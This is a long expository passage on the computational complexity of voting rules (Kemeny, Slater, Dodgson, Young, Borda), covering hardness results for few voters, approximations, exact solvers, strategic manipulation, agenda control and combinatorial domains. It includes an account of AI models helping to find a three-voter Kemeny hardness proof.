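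The case of an odd number of voters took much longer to resolve. An odd number of voters can never tie on a pair, so the diagram has an arc between every two alternatives, which makes it a tournament. The construction with midpoints depends on ties, and theorists did not know that the feedback arc set problem was NP-hard for tournaments until the work that settled the complexity of the Slater rule in 2006.

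Bachmeier and colleagues took the tournaments in existing hardness proofs and looked for small electorates that could produce them. Their method starts with one voter, whose ballot gets most of the arcs right with a margin of 1. Each additional pair of voters agrees on a chosen set of arcs and cancels out on the rest. Where such a pair contradicts the first voter, it wins by two votes to one. The tournaments that Vincent Conitzer had used for the Slater rule needed three such pairs. This proved that both the Kemeny rule and the Slater rule are NP-hard for seven voters, the first such result for any fixed odd number.

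The same method worked for two other rules that use only the direction of each majority. The first is the Banks set. An alternative belongs to this set if it beats all the others in some group of alternatives that has no majority cycle and cannot be enlarged without creating one. A simple procedure quickly finds one member, but deciding whether a particular alternative is a member is NP-hard with five voters.

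The other rule, the tournament equilibrium set, is defined recursively. A group of alternatives is "retentive" if, for each member x, the group contains every alternative the rule would choose from those that beat x. The rule selects every alternative in a retentive group that contains no smaller retentive group. Computing the set is NP-hard with seven voters.

### A proof for three voters

In 2001, Dwork and her co-authors listed the three-voter case as an open problem, and it remained one for 25 years. A proof could not rely on Conitzer's tournaments, because three voters cannot produce some of them. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses a new family of tournaments designed for three voters.

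The proof starts from an NP-hard problem called MAX CUT. Given a network of points, or vertices, joined by edges, the task is to divide the vertices into a left side and a right side so that as many edges as possible run between the two. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can do so. Peters turns any network into a three-voter election whose Kemeny score reveals the best division.

Each vertex becomes six blocks of alternatives, labelled A to F, with K alternatives in each block. Some optimal ranking keeps every block together, so a block can be treated as a single alternative that counts K times. Each block beats all the later ones in the alphabet, with three exceptions: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. The exceptions create cycles, such as the one in which D beats A, A beats B and B beats D. Three of these cycles have no arc in common, so every ranking must overrule at least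 three majorities between blocks. Of the 720 possible orders of the six blocks, only two overrule exactly three:

- ABCDEF, which overrules the three exceptions, and which stands for putting the vertex on the left;
- DAEBFC, which overrules B over D, C over D and C over E, and which stands for putting it on the right.

Overruling a fourth majority between blocks would add K² disagreements. Peters makes K so large that no savings elsewhere in the election could offset them. Every optimal ranking therefore uses one of the two orders for each vertex, and so determines a division of the network.

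Each edge becomes two single alternatives, ℓ and r. Their majorities are arranged so that ℓ adds fewer disagreements if at least one end of the edge is on the left, and r adds fewer if at least one end is on the right. At one end of the edge, ℓ loses to block A and beats the other five blocks. If the order there is ABCDEF, ℓ fits between A and B without overruling any majority. If the order is DAEBFC, no such place exists because D comes before A. ℓ must go either below D, which it beats, or above A, which beats it, and both choices add at least K disagreements. At the other end, ℓ loses to every block except F, with the same result. One end on the left is enough because ℓ can go at either end and add the same number of disagreements involving the rest of the election.

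The extra disagreements for each edge are then as follows.

| Ends of the edge | Extra for ℓ | Extra for r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the left | 0 | K | K |
| One on each side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on the right | K | 0 | K |

Each edge with both ends on the same side adds K disagreements, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements gives the division with the most edges between the sides. A fast method for computing Kemeny scores would therefore also solve MAX CUT quickly.

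Three voters can produce all these majorities. For the six blocks of a vertex, the rankings AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF give the required majorities, each by two to one. Voters 1 and 3 list the vertices in numerical order and voter 2 lists them in reverse, so the blocks of an earlier vertex beat those of a later one, also by two to one.

The edge alternatives are harder to place, because the proof prescribes which blocks each of them beats at both ends of its edge. Voter 1 places them among the blocks of the lower-numbered end and voter 3 among those of the higher-numbered end. Voter 2 places them among the blocks of the vertex halfway between, and Peters numbers the vertices so that this vertex always exists. At the lower-numbered end, voter 2 ranks the edge alternatives above all six blocks and voter 3 ranks them below all six, so these two voters cancel out and voter 1's ballot alone decides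 which blocks ℓ and r beat. At the higher-numbered end, voters 1 and 2 cancel out and voter 3 decides. Three ballots can therefore specify all the detail the proof requires.

The voters in this election are not unanimous on any pair of alternatives, so every margin is 1 and the proof also covers the Slater rule. Adding pairs of opposite ballots extends the proof to every larger odd number of voters, including five, which had also been an open case. The Kemeny rule is therefore easy for one or two voters and NP-hard for every fixed number from three up. The result also applies to some related rules. For example, finding the ranking that minimises the greatest distance to any single voter was known to be NP-hard with four voters, and Peters notes that this now holds with three.

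### How AI models found the proof

Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. In July 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model running in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents, found a proof after working on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. The prompt included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and a warning not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, an approach that had failed in earlier attempts. The proof was complicated. It used 26 alternatives to represent a vertex, while the final version uses six blocks.

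Peters then had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify the proof over many rounds, and asked Claude to work towards a proof for three voters. Claude made little progress but left notes and scripts. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was given these and the five-voter proof, and found a three-voter proof in roughly four hours. Peters says the human contribution was mainly simplification, as well as writing the paper, which was left to a human because current models "are really very bad at explaining their thinking to humans". With help from Claude models, Peters also formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

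Péter Madarasi reached the same result independently and had almost finished writing it up when Peters's paper appeared. The proof, in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, also starts from MAX CUT and represents each vertex by six blocks with two optimal orders. The blocks have different majorities from those in Peters's proof, and the optimal orders contradict only two of them.

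Madarasi also proves that, with three voters, deciding whether a particular alternative comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for parallel access to NP, the same class as when the number of voters is unrestricted. By that measure, going from three voters to millions does not make the winner problem harder, at least when the input lists every ballot. Confirming that a given ranking is optimal is also hard. If it is not optimal, a better ranking is a proof of that which can be checked quickly. But if it is optimal, there is in general no short proof unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which theorists believe they are not.

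The smallest electorates for which these papers prove hardness are as follows.

| Rule | Voters | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 3 | Peters; *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* |
| Slater | 3 | The same two papers |
| Banks set | 5 | Bachmeier and colleagues |
| Tournament equilibrium set | 7 | Bachmeier and colleagues |

Premise 2 is correct for these four rules. Having few voters does not in general make them easy to compute, although the last two might be easy with fewer voters than the table gives.

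### Agreement matters more than the number of voters

Agreement among voters can make the Kemeny rule easy to compute. Suppose that in every pairwise contest, more than two thirds of the voters prefer the same alternative. If the majorities formed a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, fewer than a third of the voters would dissent from each majority. The dissenters would add up to less than the whole electorate, so at least one voter would agree with all three majorities. That voter would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible. Any tournament with a cycle also has a cycle of three, so the majorities cannot form a cycle of any length. They therefore form a ranking, and because it agrees with every majority, it is the only Kemeny ranking.

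Madarasi proves that the two-thirds threshold is exact. For any fixed number of voters from three up, the Kemeny rule is easy to compute if every majority exceeds two thirds, and NP-hard if majorities need only reach two thirds or some lower level. With 100 voters, for example, elections in which every majority has at least 67 votes are easy, while those in which every majority has exactly 66 are NP-hard.

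The proof for 66 votes shows that the number of voters has little to do with the difficulty. It starts with a hard three-voter election in which every contest between two alternatives ends two to one, and replaces each ballot with 32 copies. That gives 96 voters and majorities of 64 to 32. It then adds two pairs of voters, with opposite ballots within each pair. Each pair adds one vote to both sides of every contest, so every majority becomes 66 to 34. The hundred voters have the same Kemeny rankings as the original three. Likewise, a country of any size would pose a three-voter problem if it were divided into three equal blocs and everyone in a bloc submitted the same ranking.

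A two-thirds majority on every pair is a demanding condition, especially with many alternatives, since voters may well split evenly between two that are nearly identical. But an election can be easy without it as long as the majorities contain no cycle, and cycles seem to be fairly rare in practice. Bachmeier and colleagues examined 354 tie-free tournaments from PrefLib, a library of election data whose data sets have between 4 and 44,000 voters. In 294 of them, the majorities contained no cycle, so the Kemeny ranking follows directly from the margin table. Another 58 had majorities that three voters could have produced. The remaining two were the largest. One had 240 alternatives and needed five voters to produce its majorities, and the program did not finish within a day on the other, which had 242.

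In 353 of these 354 elections, at most five suitable voters could therefore replace the whole electorate without changing the Slater result. The Kemeny result might change, because five voters usually could not reproduce the margins. PrefLib consists of data that researchers have contributed, including sushi preferences and Formula One results, so cycles may be more common in other elections.

Cycles may involve only some of the alternatives. Suppose the alternatives fall into groups such that every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. Michel Truchon showed in 1998 that every Kemeny ranking then keeps the groups in that order, so a program can rank each group separately. If 1,000 alternatives fall into 100 groups of ten, the dynamic program over subsets visits about 100,000 subsets in total, instead of 2^1000.

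### Is an exact answer necessary?

NP-hardness concerns the exact optimum, but a ranking with slightly more disagreements may serve just as well. One simple method is to choose the ballot with the lowest Kemeny score. For n voters, its score is at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum over all rankings, because the distance between two ballots is at most the sum of their distances to the Kemeny ranking. This bound is tighter when there are fewer voters, so by this measure small electorates are easier than large ones. With three voters, the best ballot has at most a third more disagreements than the minimum.

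Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list guarantees for three other methods, which hold for any number of voters:

- The "footrule" ranking, which minimises the total distance between each alternative's position in the collective ranking and its positions on the ballots, has at most 2 times the minimum Kemeny score.
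- Ranking the alternatives by how many pairwise contests they win, as under the Copeland rule, gives at most 4 times the minimum.
- Ranking them by the total share of voters who prefer other alternatives to them, lowest first, gives at most 5 times the minimum. This is the same as ranking them by Borda score.

Of these methods, only the Copeland ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first.

In theory one can get much closer. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy published a polynomial-time approximation scheme for the Kemeny rule in 2007. For any fixed ε above 0, such a scheme finds a ranking whose score is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time polynomial in the size of the election. It can get within 1 per cent of the minimum, or within 0.01 per cent. But the running time may increase very quickly as ε shrinks, so a scheme of this kind is not necessarily practical.

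The hard elections in Peters's proof show how much an approximation leaves out. A triangle is about the smallest interesting network for MAX CUT. Peters's construction spreads its three vertices over 18 numbered places and sets K to 1,000 × 19⁴, or about 130 million, giving an election with some 14 billion alternatives. One more edge crossing between the sides changes the Kemeny score by K, out of a total of about 10^20 disagreements, or roughly one part in 770 billion. An approximation to within 1 per cent would miss this difference, though for most purposes that wouldn't matter.

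Peters chose K to simplify the proof rather than to keep the election small. Madarasi's construction uses fewer alternatives, but it still turns a network of five vertices into an election with 61,460 of them. Both proofs show that the difficulty keeps growing as alternatives are added, even if no voters are. They don't show that three voters with 30 alternatives pose a serious problem, and the dynamic program can handle an election of that size.

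An approximate score is less satisfactory if the purpose is to choose a winner. Among Peter, Paul and James, the best ranking with Peter on top scores 12 and the best with Paul on top scores 13, about 8 per cent more. An approximation to within 10 per cent could therefore elect the wrong person. A guarantee of twice the minimum would be worthless here, since even the worst ranking, James, Paul, Peter, scores only 21. The precision an election needs depends on how close the leading alternatives are, which one cannot know without computing their scores or at least good bounds on them.

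### What exact solvers can handle

Exact methods also do far better in practice than in the worst case. The usual approach is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of alternatives, showing which comes first. For every three alternatives, it also needs constraints that rule out a cycle. With 1,000 alternatives, the program has 499,500 variables and about 332 million constraints. Problems of that size are hard for general-purpose software, so settling as many pairs as possible beforehand helps.

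Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, develop a test for doing this. Suppose that a majority prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x with a set Z of other alternatives in between. The ranking can be repaired by moving x up to just above y or by moving y down to just below x. Both repairs follow the majority on x and y, but each may overrule majorities that involve Z. Phung and Hamel take a weighted average of the effects of the two repairs. If the average is an improvement for every possible Z, at least one of the repairs is always an improvement, so no optimal ranking can put y above x.

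With δ for majority margins, the condition is that, for some weights α and β that are at least 0 and add up to 1,

δ(x, y) > Σ max(0, α × δ(y, z) + β × δ(z, x)),

where the sum runs over every alternative z that could still come between y and x. Each pair that the test settles rules out some of these alternatives for other pairs, so the program repeats the test until it makes no more progress. In an example with eight alternatives and four voters, the test and an extension of it settle all 28 pairs, which gives a Kemeny ranking without any search.

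A further step splits the alternatives into groups that can be ranked separately, and the remaining pairs then go to the integer program. Phung and Hamel report that this combination can solve elections with up to 1,000 alternatives. The dynamic program was practical for up to about 30.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the dynamic program's limit applies to every election of that size, while the newer methods depend on how much the voters agree. The test works best when δ(x, y) is large and few alternatives can come between x and y. In a three-voter election where every contest ends two to one, all the margins are 1. If y beats some z and z beats x, then z adds α + β = 1 to the sum, whatever the weights, and the test fails. The test can therefore settle a pair in such an election only if the pair forms no majority cycle with any alternative that might still come between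 them. In the hard elections that Peters and Madarasi construct, such cycles run through the blocks of every vertex.

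## Problems in which the number of voters matters

Premise 2 holds for the Kemeny rule but not for the Dodgson and Young rules, which become hard to compute only when the numbers of voters and alternatives both grow. Premise 1 also has exceptions, but they concern attempts to influence an election rather than finding its winner.

### Keeping or removing each voter

Under the Young rule, each voter is either kept or removed, so n voters give 2^n possible electorates. Caragiannis and colleagues give a six-voter example in which shortcuts fail. Two voters rank the alternatives abcd, and the other four rank them abdc, cadb, dbac and dbca.

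Alternative a beats each of the others by four votes to two, so a wins. The score of b is harder to find. Under Young's original definition, where a tie is enough, at least two voters must be removed, because b trails a by two votes. Removing one abcd voter and the cadb voter is enough, so b's score is 2. Removing both abcd voters would tie b with a, but those voters also preferred b to d, so b would then lose to d by three votes to one.

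With strict majorities, no removal works. Only the dbac and dbca voters prefer b to a, so b can beat a only if they outnumber everyone else who remains. But these voters all prefer d to b, so b then loses to d.

A program that tries all 64 subsets avoids these traps. With 30 voters and 1,000 alternatives, trying every subset takes about 3 × 10^13 comparisons, or nine hours at a billion a second. With 50 voters, it would take almost 1,800 years. Doubling the number of alternatives only doubles these times. The Young rule is therefore easy to compute for a small committee, even with a very long list of alternatives, but the time this method takes grows exponentially with the number of voters.

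Giving the voters unequal weights does not change this. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that, for any fixed number of weighted voters, both the Young and the Dodgson winner can be found in polynomial time. This holds whether changes to every voter's ballot count equally or changes to a heavier voter's ballot count for more.

### Why few voters help less under the Dodgson rule

With n voters and m alternatives, there are up to m^n combinations to try under the Dodgson rule, compared with 2^n under the Young rule. Fellows and colleagues proved that computing the Dodgson score is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, so the running time of any algorithm for it probably has an exponent that grows with n.

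Fellows and colleagues start their proof from a network whose points have k different colours. The problem is to pick one point of each colour so that every two chosen points are joined by an edge. They translate this into an election with 4 × (k(k − 1)/2 + k) voters, which is 24 voters for three colours and 60 for five. For a fixed number of colours, a larger network adds alternatives but no voters.

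Half of the voters serve only to set the starting position, in which the alternative x needs exactly one more vote against each of the rivals that matter. Their ballots have a long row of dummy alternatives directly above x, so raising x past any of those rivals there would take too many swaps.

The other ballots come in pairs, and each pair encodes a choice of one value from a range. Both ballots in a pair rank a series of marker alternatives above x, but in opposite orders. To gain a vote against every marker, x has to pass each of them on one ballot or the other, and the limit on swaps prevents it from passing any of them twice. If x passes the first seven markers on one ballot, it passes all the rest on the other. The point in the series where x changes from one ballot to the other determines the value.

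Each colour has a dial that selects a point, and each pair of colours has a dial that selects an edge. Other alternatives, placed between the markers, represent the edges. On an edge dial, x passes all of these alternatives except the ones for the selected edge. It can make up the missing votes on the colour dials only if those dials are set to the two ends of that edge. So x can win within the limit only if all the selected points are joined to each other.

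Under the Dodgson rule, the number of ways to raise an alternative on a ballot grows with the number of alternatives, so a longer list lets the same few voters encode a larger problem. The Young rule only keeps or removes each ballot, however many alternatives it ranks. This explains why having few voters makes the Young rule easy to compute but gives a much weaker guarantee for the Dodgson rule.

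### Alternatives that almost win

The comparison between Dodgson's and Young's rules reverses if the parameter is the number of changes an alternative needs to become a Condorcet winner. *Parameterized Computational Complexity of Dodgson and Young Elections* (Betzler, Guo and Niedermeier, 2008) proves that computing the Dodgson score is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of swaps. Computing the Young score is W[2]-complete in the number of removed voters, which is stronger evidence of difficulty than W[1]-hardness.

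A dynamic program can compute the Dodgson score by going through the ballots one at a time. For each combination of votes gained so far, it stores the fewest swaps needed to gain them. In the eleven-voter election between Peter, Paul and James, James needs one more vote against Peter and four more against Paul. That gives 2 × 5 = 10 combinations, which the program updates once per ballot. An alternative with a score of at most k needs at most k extra votes, so there are at most 2^k combinations. The time grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

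No comparable method is known for the Young rule. A brute-force check of whether an alternative could win if ten of a million voters were removed would involve trying about 10^53 sets of ten. When there are many alternatives, a larger electorate can therefore make it hard to compute how many voters must be removed for an alternative to win, even when the number is small.

### A greedy algorithm that works better with more voters

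Large electorates can also make a hard rule easier, as the linear program for the Dodgson score has already shown. Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*, found an even simpler method, which usually gives the exact score and indicates when it has done so. To score an alternative a:

1. For each rival that a does not yet beat, count how many more votes a needs.
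2. Count the ballots on which that rival stands immediately above a.
3. If there are enough such ballots for every rival, add up the votes needed and return the total, marked "definitely". Otherwise, return an estimate marked "maybe".

A "definitely" answer is always correct. Each swap gains one vote against one rival, so no method can use fewer swaps than the total number of votes needed. Only one alternative is immediately above *a* on each ballot, so the swaps for different rivals are always on different ballots.

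James needs one more vote against Peter and four more against Paul. Peter is immediately above him on two ballots, and Paul is on seven. The algorithm returns 1 + 4 = 5 with the label "definitely", which means that 5 is his Dodgson score. The number of steps needed to score one alternative is about the number of voters times the number of alternatives, so scoring all ten alternatives in an election with ten million voters takes about a billion steps.

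The algorithm fails when rivals too rarely stand immediately above a. Suppose that every voter is equally likely to cast any of the m! rankings, independently of the others. Each rival then stands immediately above a on about n/m ballots. The number of extra votes that a needs is typically of the order of √n, which grows more slowly. Homan and Hemaspaandra proved that the chance of a "maybe" for even one alternative is less than

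2(m² − m) × e^(−n/8m²).

For ten alternatives, this is 180 × e^(−n/800).

- With 1,000 voters, the bound is 180 × e^(−1.25), or about 52. A probability can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing.
- With 10,000 voters, it is 180 × e^(−12.5), or about 0.0007. The algorithm finds every score, and marks it "definitely", in all but at most one in 1,500 elections.

The poor result for 1,000 voters is due more to the proof than to the algorithm. The proof covers only cases in which no rival has more than 525 votes against a, and random ballots often produce a wider split. But each rival is immediately above a on about 100 ballots, so the algorithm usually succeeds until the split reaches about 600 to 400. That is more than six standard deviations from an even split, so failures should be extremely rare even with 1,000 voters.

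The bound is useful only if the number of voters grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of alternatives. With 100 alternatives, it drops below 1 at about 790,000 voters and is around 10^−50 at ten million. The integer programs that guarantee an exact Dodgson score would be infeasible with 100 alternatives. For random ballots, extra voters therefore make this NP-hard rule easier to compute.

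### Ballots that are not random

Social choice theorists have long criticised the unrealistic assumption that voters choose their rankings at random. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Xia and Zheng (2022) tested how much depends on this assumption. In their semi-random models, an imaginary opponent who wants the computation to be hard chooses part of the election, and the rest is random.

In one model, the opponent picks a ranking for each voter, who casts it with a small probability and otherwise casts a completely random ballot. Xia and Zheng let that probability be as high as 1/m, where m is the number of alternatives, so with ten alternatives the opponent controls up to about one ballot in ten. The greedy algorithm still works if the electorate is large enough. For any one alternative, the chance of a "maybe" is less than 2(m − 1) × e^(−n/72m²), where n is the number of voters. With ten alternatives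 and 10,000 voters, this bound is about 4.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With 100,000 voters, it is about one in 60,000.

The algorithm still works because the opponent's influence is limited. With ten alternatives, the opponent can give a rival an expected 55 per cent of the vote against *a*, so *a* needs about 5 per cent more. The random ballots alone put that rival immediately above *a* on an expected 9 per cent of all ballots, which is more than *a* needs.

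The Kemeny rule remains hard to compute in the same model unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial expected time. Theorists consider that equality very unlikely. With n voters, the random parts of the ballots largely cancel out, leaving errors of order √n in the majority margins, while the opponent's part grows in proportion to n. With enough voters, the opponent can therefore make the margins closely follow a graph for which the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute. Extra voters make this hard pattern clearer, whereas they help the greedy Dodgson algorithm by supplying more useful ballots. The proof for the Kemeny rule needs the number of voters to grow faster than the twelfth power of the number of alternatives.

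The results for the Dodgson rule are worse in a second model, where the opponent controls the top of each ballot and chance shuffles the rest. This reflects the fact that people often know their favourites but rank the remaining alternatives carelessly. The controlled part can be small, such as the top 100 of 10,000 alternatives. Xia and Zheng proved that computing Dodgson and Young scores is still hard in this model, again unless NP equals ZPP. Adding alternatives at the bottom of every ballot does not change the score of any alternative above them, so the opponent can place a hard election at the top and let chance order the rest.

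The two results for the Dodgson rule are consistent because they apply to different kinds of elections. The hardness proof constructs elections with more alternatives than voters, as when a committee ranks thousands of documents. The greedy algorithm's guarantee requires far more voters than alternatives, as in a national election with five parties. There has been little research on ballots that are neither nearly random nor fixed at the top.

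*The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (Xia and Zheng, 2020) also gives a modest positive result for the Kemeny rule. The result assumes that each voter starts from a central ranking and departs from it at random, with larger departures less likely. If the central rankings are close together and the departures are small, a dynamic program finds the Kemeny ranking in polynomial time with high probability. The result depends on agreement among the voters, not on their number.

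### Strategic voting with unequal votes

Some questions about an election are computationally hard even with three alternatives, such as whether a group of voters can get its favourite elected by voting strategically. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, studied this question for coalitions that know how everyone else will vote.

If all votes count equally, the coalition's problem is easy when there are few alternatives, because only the number of members casting each ballot matters. With three alternatives there are six possible ballots, and a coalition of 100 members has about 97 million possible combinations of ballot totals, all of which a computer can check. For any fixed number of alternatives, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the size of the coalition.

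This changes when votes are unequal, as they are among shareholders, because it then matters who casts which ballot. Suppose a company chooses between a, b and p under the Borda rule. Twenty small shareholders with one vote each rank them abp, and twenty more rank them bap. That gives a and b 60 points each and p none. Four large shareholders, with 15, 12, 9 and 6 votes, want p to win.

They should all rank p first, which gives p 2 × 42 = 84 points. Each must also rank either a or b second, which adds 42 points between the two. To keep both below 84, the coalition can give each at most 23 of these points. Every holding is a multiple of 3, so the limit is 21, and the coalition must split its votes exactly in half. It can do so with 15 + 6 on one side and 12 + 9 on the other, and p wins with 84 points to 81 each for a and b.

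If the holdings were 15, 12, 12 and 3, the total would still be 42, but no group of shareholders would hold exactly 21 votes. The closest split would be 18 to 24, which would leave p tied with a or b.

PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, is NP-complete. Conitzer and his co-authors showed that any such list can be turned into an election of this kind, so the coalition's problem is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard with three alternatives under every rule that awards points by position, except plurality, where members vote for their favourite. Under the Copeland rule, the problem becomes hard at four alternatives. In a knockout tournament of pairwise votes, it is always easy if the draw is known in advance, but it becomes hard at seven alternatives if the draw is random and takes place after the vote.

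This is a narrow exception to the idea that adding voters adds little computation when there are few alternatives. A program can solve PARTITION by keeping a table of every sum it can reach, adding one member at a time. For 100 shareholders with a million votes between them, that takes about 100 million steps. The problem becomes intractable only if the coalition is large and the weights have very many digits. Even then, finding the winner remains trivial. The coalition faces the hard problem, and Conitzer and his co-authors regard that as an advantage because it might discourage strategic voting.

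Preventing an alternative from winning is usually easier than making one win. Under the Borda and Copeland rules, a coalition can try each of the other alternatives in turn, ranking it first and the unwanted one last. If every attempt fails, the coalition cannot stop the unwanted alternative from winning. The same calculation can show whether uncounted ballots could still make the current leader lose.

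Uncertainty about the votes makes the problem hard again. Suppose that the votes have unequal weights and that some voters are equally likely to cast any ballot. Deciding whether p has any chance of winning is then as hard as the coalition's problem, because p has a chance exactly when some combination of the unknown ballots would elect p.

### Changing the list of alternatives

An organiser can also influence an election by changing the alternatives. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a hiring committee whose few members consider hundreds of applicants. Whoever draws up the shortlist may be able to predict how colleagues will vote and could add or remove applicants to help a favourite.

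With few alternatives, the organiser can try every possible shortlist. Twenty applicants, for example, give about a million shortlists. Having few voters often helps much less. Under the Borda rule, deciding whether adding a limited number of alternatives can make a particular alternative win is NP-hard even with only ten voters, and so is the same question about deleting alternatives. Under the Copeland rule, the hardness proofs use 20 voters for adding and 26 for deleting. Under both rules, the problems may also be hard with fewer voters than the proofs use.

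The results for plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, are more mixed. Making a chosen alternative win by deleting others is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, but doing so by adding others is W[1]-hard. Under the veto rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, both problems are W[1]-hard.

As with strategic voting, stopping an alternative from winning is easier than making one win. Under the Borda and Copeland rules, the organiser can solve the stopping problem in polynomial time, however many voters there are. Under plurality and veto, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, because many of the alternatives are interchangeable. To stop d, for instance, it may be enough to know which voters prefer each alternative to d. Ten voters allow at most 2^10 = 1,024 such patterns, even with 100,000 alternatives.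 Similarly, a small number of alternatives limits the number of different ballots, so identical ballots can be grouped.

Chen and colleagues proved the most extreme result, which concerns alternatives that have to be removed in bundles. For example, a committee that rejects an applicant for having too few publications may also have to reject everyone with fewer. Making a given alternative win by deleting a limited number of bundles is NP-hard even with one voter, under every rule that elects an alternative whenever all voters rank it first.

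With a single voter, the organiser has to remove every alternative that the voter ranks above the organiser's favourite. Deciding whether a given number of bundles can cover all those alternatives is the NP-hard problem SET COVER. Since a single voter has no one to disagree with, the difficulty comes entirely from the alternatives and how they are bundled.

### Few alternatives compared with few voters

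Of the problems below, only the one that involves unequal votes is hard with a fixed number of alternatives. "Tractable" means fixed-parameter tractable.

| Problem | Few alternatives (m fixed) | Few voters (n fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | Polynomial even if m grows | Polynomial even if n grows |
| Kemeny or Slater ranking | Tractable | NP-hard from three voters |
| Dodgson winner | Tractable | Polynomial, but W[1]-hard, so the exponent probably has to grow with n |
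| Young winner | Tractable | Tractable, by trying 2^n subsets |
| Making an alternative win under the Borda rule through a coalition with unequal votes | NP-hard from three alternatives | Polynomial if m is also fixed |
| Making an alternative win under the Borda rule by adding or deleting others | Tractable, by trying 2^m lists | NP-hard with ten voters |
| Making an alternative win under plurality by adding others | Tractable, by trying 2^m lists | Polynomial, but W[1]-hard |
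| Making an alternative win by deleting bundles of others | Tractable for the rules in this table | NP-hard with one voter |

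## Alternatives too numerous to list

All the running times so far assume that an algorithm can go through the alternatives one by one. Premise 3 is that an AI system has far too many possible behaviours for this. The premise is correct about the number, but a huge set of alternatives is not always hard to search. The difficulty depends on how briefly one can describe the alternatives and people's preferences over them.

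### Counting texts

If each token, or word fragment, is chosen from 50,000 options, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible replies of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many to list. Even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2^100 replies, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the set of responses "effectively unbounded", which is why developers use a learned scoring function, or reward model, instead of a list.

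Even the Borda rule is infeasible with a list this long, but each text on the list is short. A token takes about 16 bits, so a text of a hundred tokens fits into 200 bytes. The useful measure of size is therefore the length of a succinct description, which is far shorter than a list of the alternatives. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in that length.

### Thirty yes-or-no issues

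*Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) studies decisions in which each alternative is a combination of choices. In November 2012, for example, Californians voted on 11 propositions, which gave 2,048 possible combinations. Choosing a menu or a committee has the same structure.

Thirty yes-or-no issues have 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. Writing down an arbitrary ranking of them takes nearly four gigabytes, and there are too many possible rankings for any encoding to do better on all of them. A ballot can be short only if the voter's preferences follow a pattern.

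The simplest pattern is independence, where a voter's preferred answer on one issue does not depend on the answers to the others. Each ballot then needs only 30 answers, and a majority vote on each issue takes 30n steps for n voters, or 300 million steps for ten million voters.

If no issue is tied, only the combination that follows the majority on every issue could be a Condorcet winner. Any other combination goes against the majority on at least one issue, and changing that issue alone gives a combination that the same majority prefers.

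Deciding each issue by majority vote can produce an outcome that a majority likes less than another alternative. Suppose five voters consider three issues equally important. Two want yes on all three (YYY), and the others want YNN, NYN and NNY. Yes wins every issue by three votes to two, so the outcome is YYY. But the last three voters each get their way on only one issue and would get their way on two with NNN, so a majority prefers NNN to YYY.

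Even the Borda rule becomes feasible under a stronger assumption. Suppose each voter also ranks the issues by importance, and would rather win a more important issue than all the less important ones together. A combination then gets 2^29 points from a voter for having the voter's preferred answer on the most important issue, 2^28 for the next, and so on down to 1. With three issues, the values are 4, 2 and 1. A combination with the preferred answer on the first and third gets 5 points, which is its Borda score because the voter ranks exactly five of the eight combinations below it. A program can add up the points for yes and no on each issue separately, so it finds the Borda winner among a billion combinations in about 30n additions for n voters.

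### When one issue depends on another

Two of the Californian propositions, 30 and 38, would have raised taxes for education. A voter who wanted one but not both could not sensibly decide how to vote on 38 without knowing the result for 30.

Ignoring such connections can lead to a result that nobody wants. In an example from Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, also presented in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024), 13 people vote on three issues. Three vote YNN, three NYN and three NNY, while YYY, YYN, YNY and NYY get one vote each. No wins every issue by seven votes to six, so the result is NNN, which nobody voted for. If the issues are three possible sites for a clinic and everyone wants at least one clinic, all 13 voters consider NNN the worst outcome.

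Endriss lists several other ways to vote on connected issues, and all of them have a cost:

- People could vote directly on combinations. With 30 issues and ten million voters, there would be over a hundred combinations for every voter, so the plurality winner might have only a handful of votes.
- An organiser could select a few combinations in advance, which makes counting easy but gives the organiser great influence.
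- Voters could name only their favourite combination, but the voting rule would then have to guess how they rank the others.
- Voters could decide the issues one at a time, learning each result before the next vote. This takes 30 rounds. It is safe from such paradoxes if there is an order in which everyone's preferences depend only on issues already decided, an assumption that Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, consider quite restrictive.
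- Voters could describe their preferences, including the connections, in a compact language. This keeps all the information, but a computer then has to find the best combination.

### A single voter can pose a hard problem

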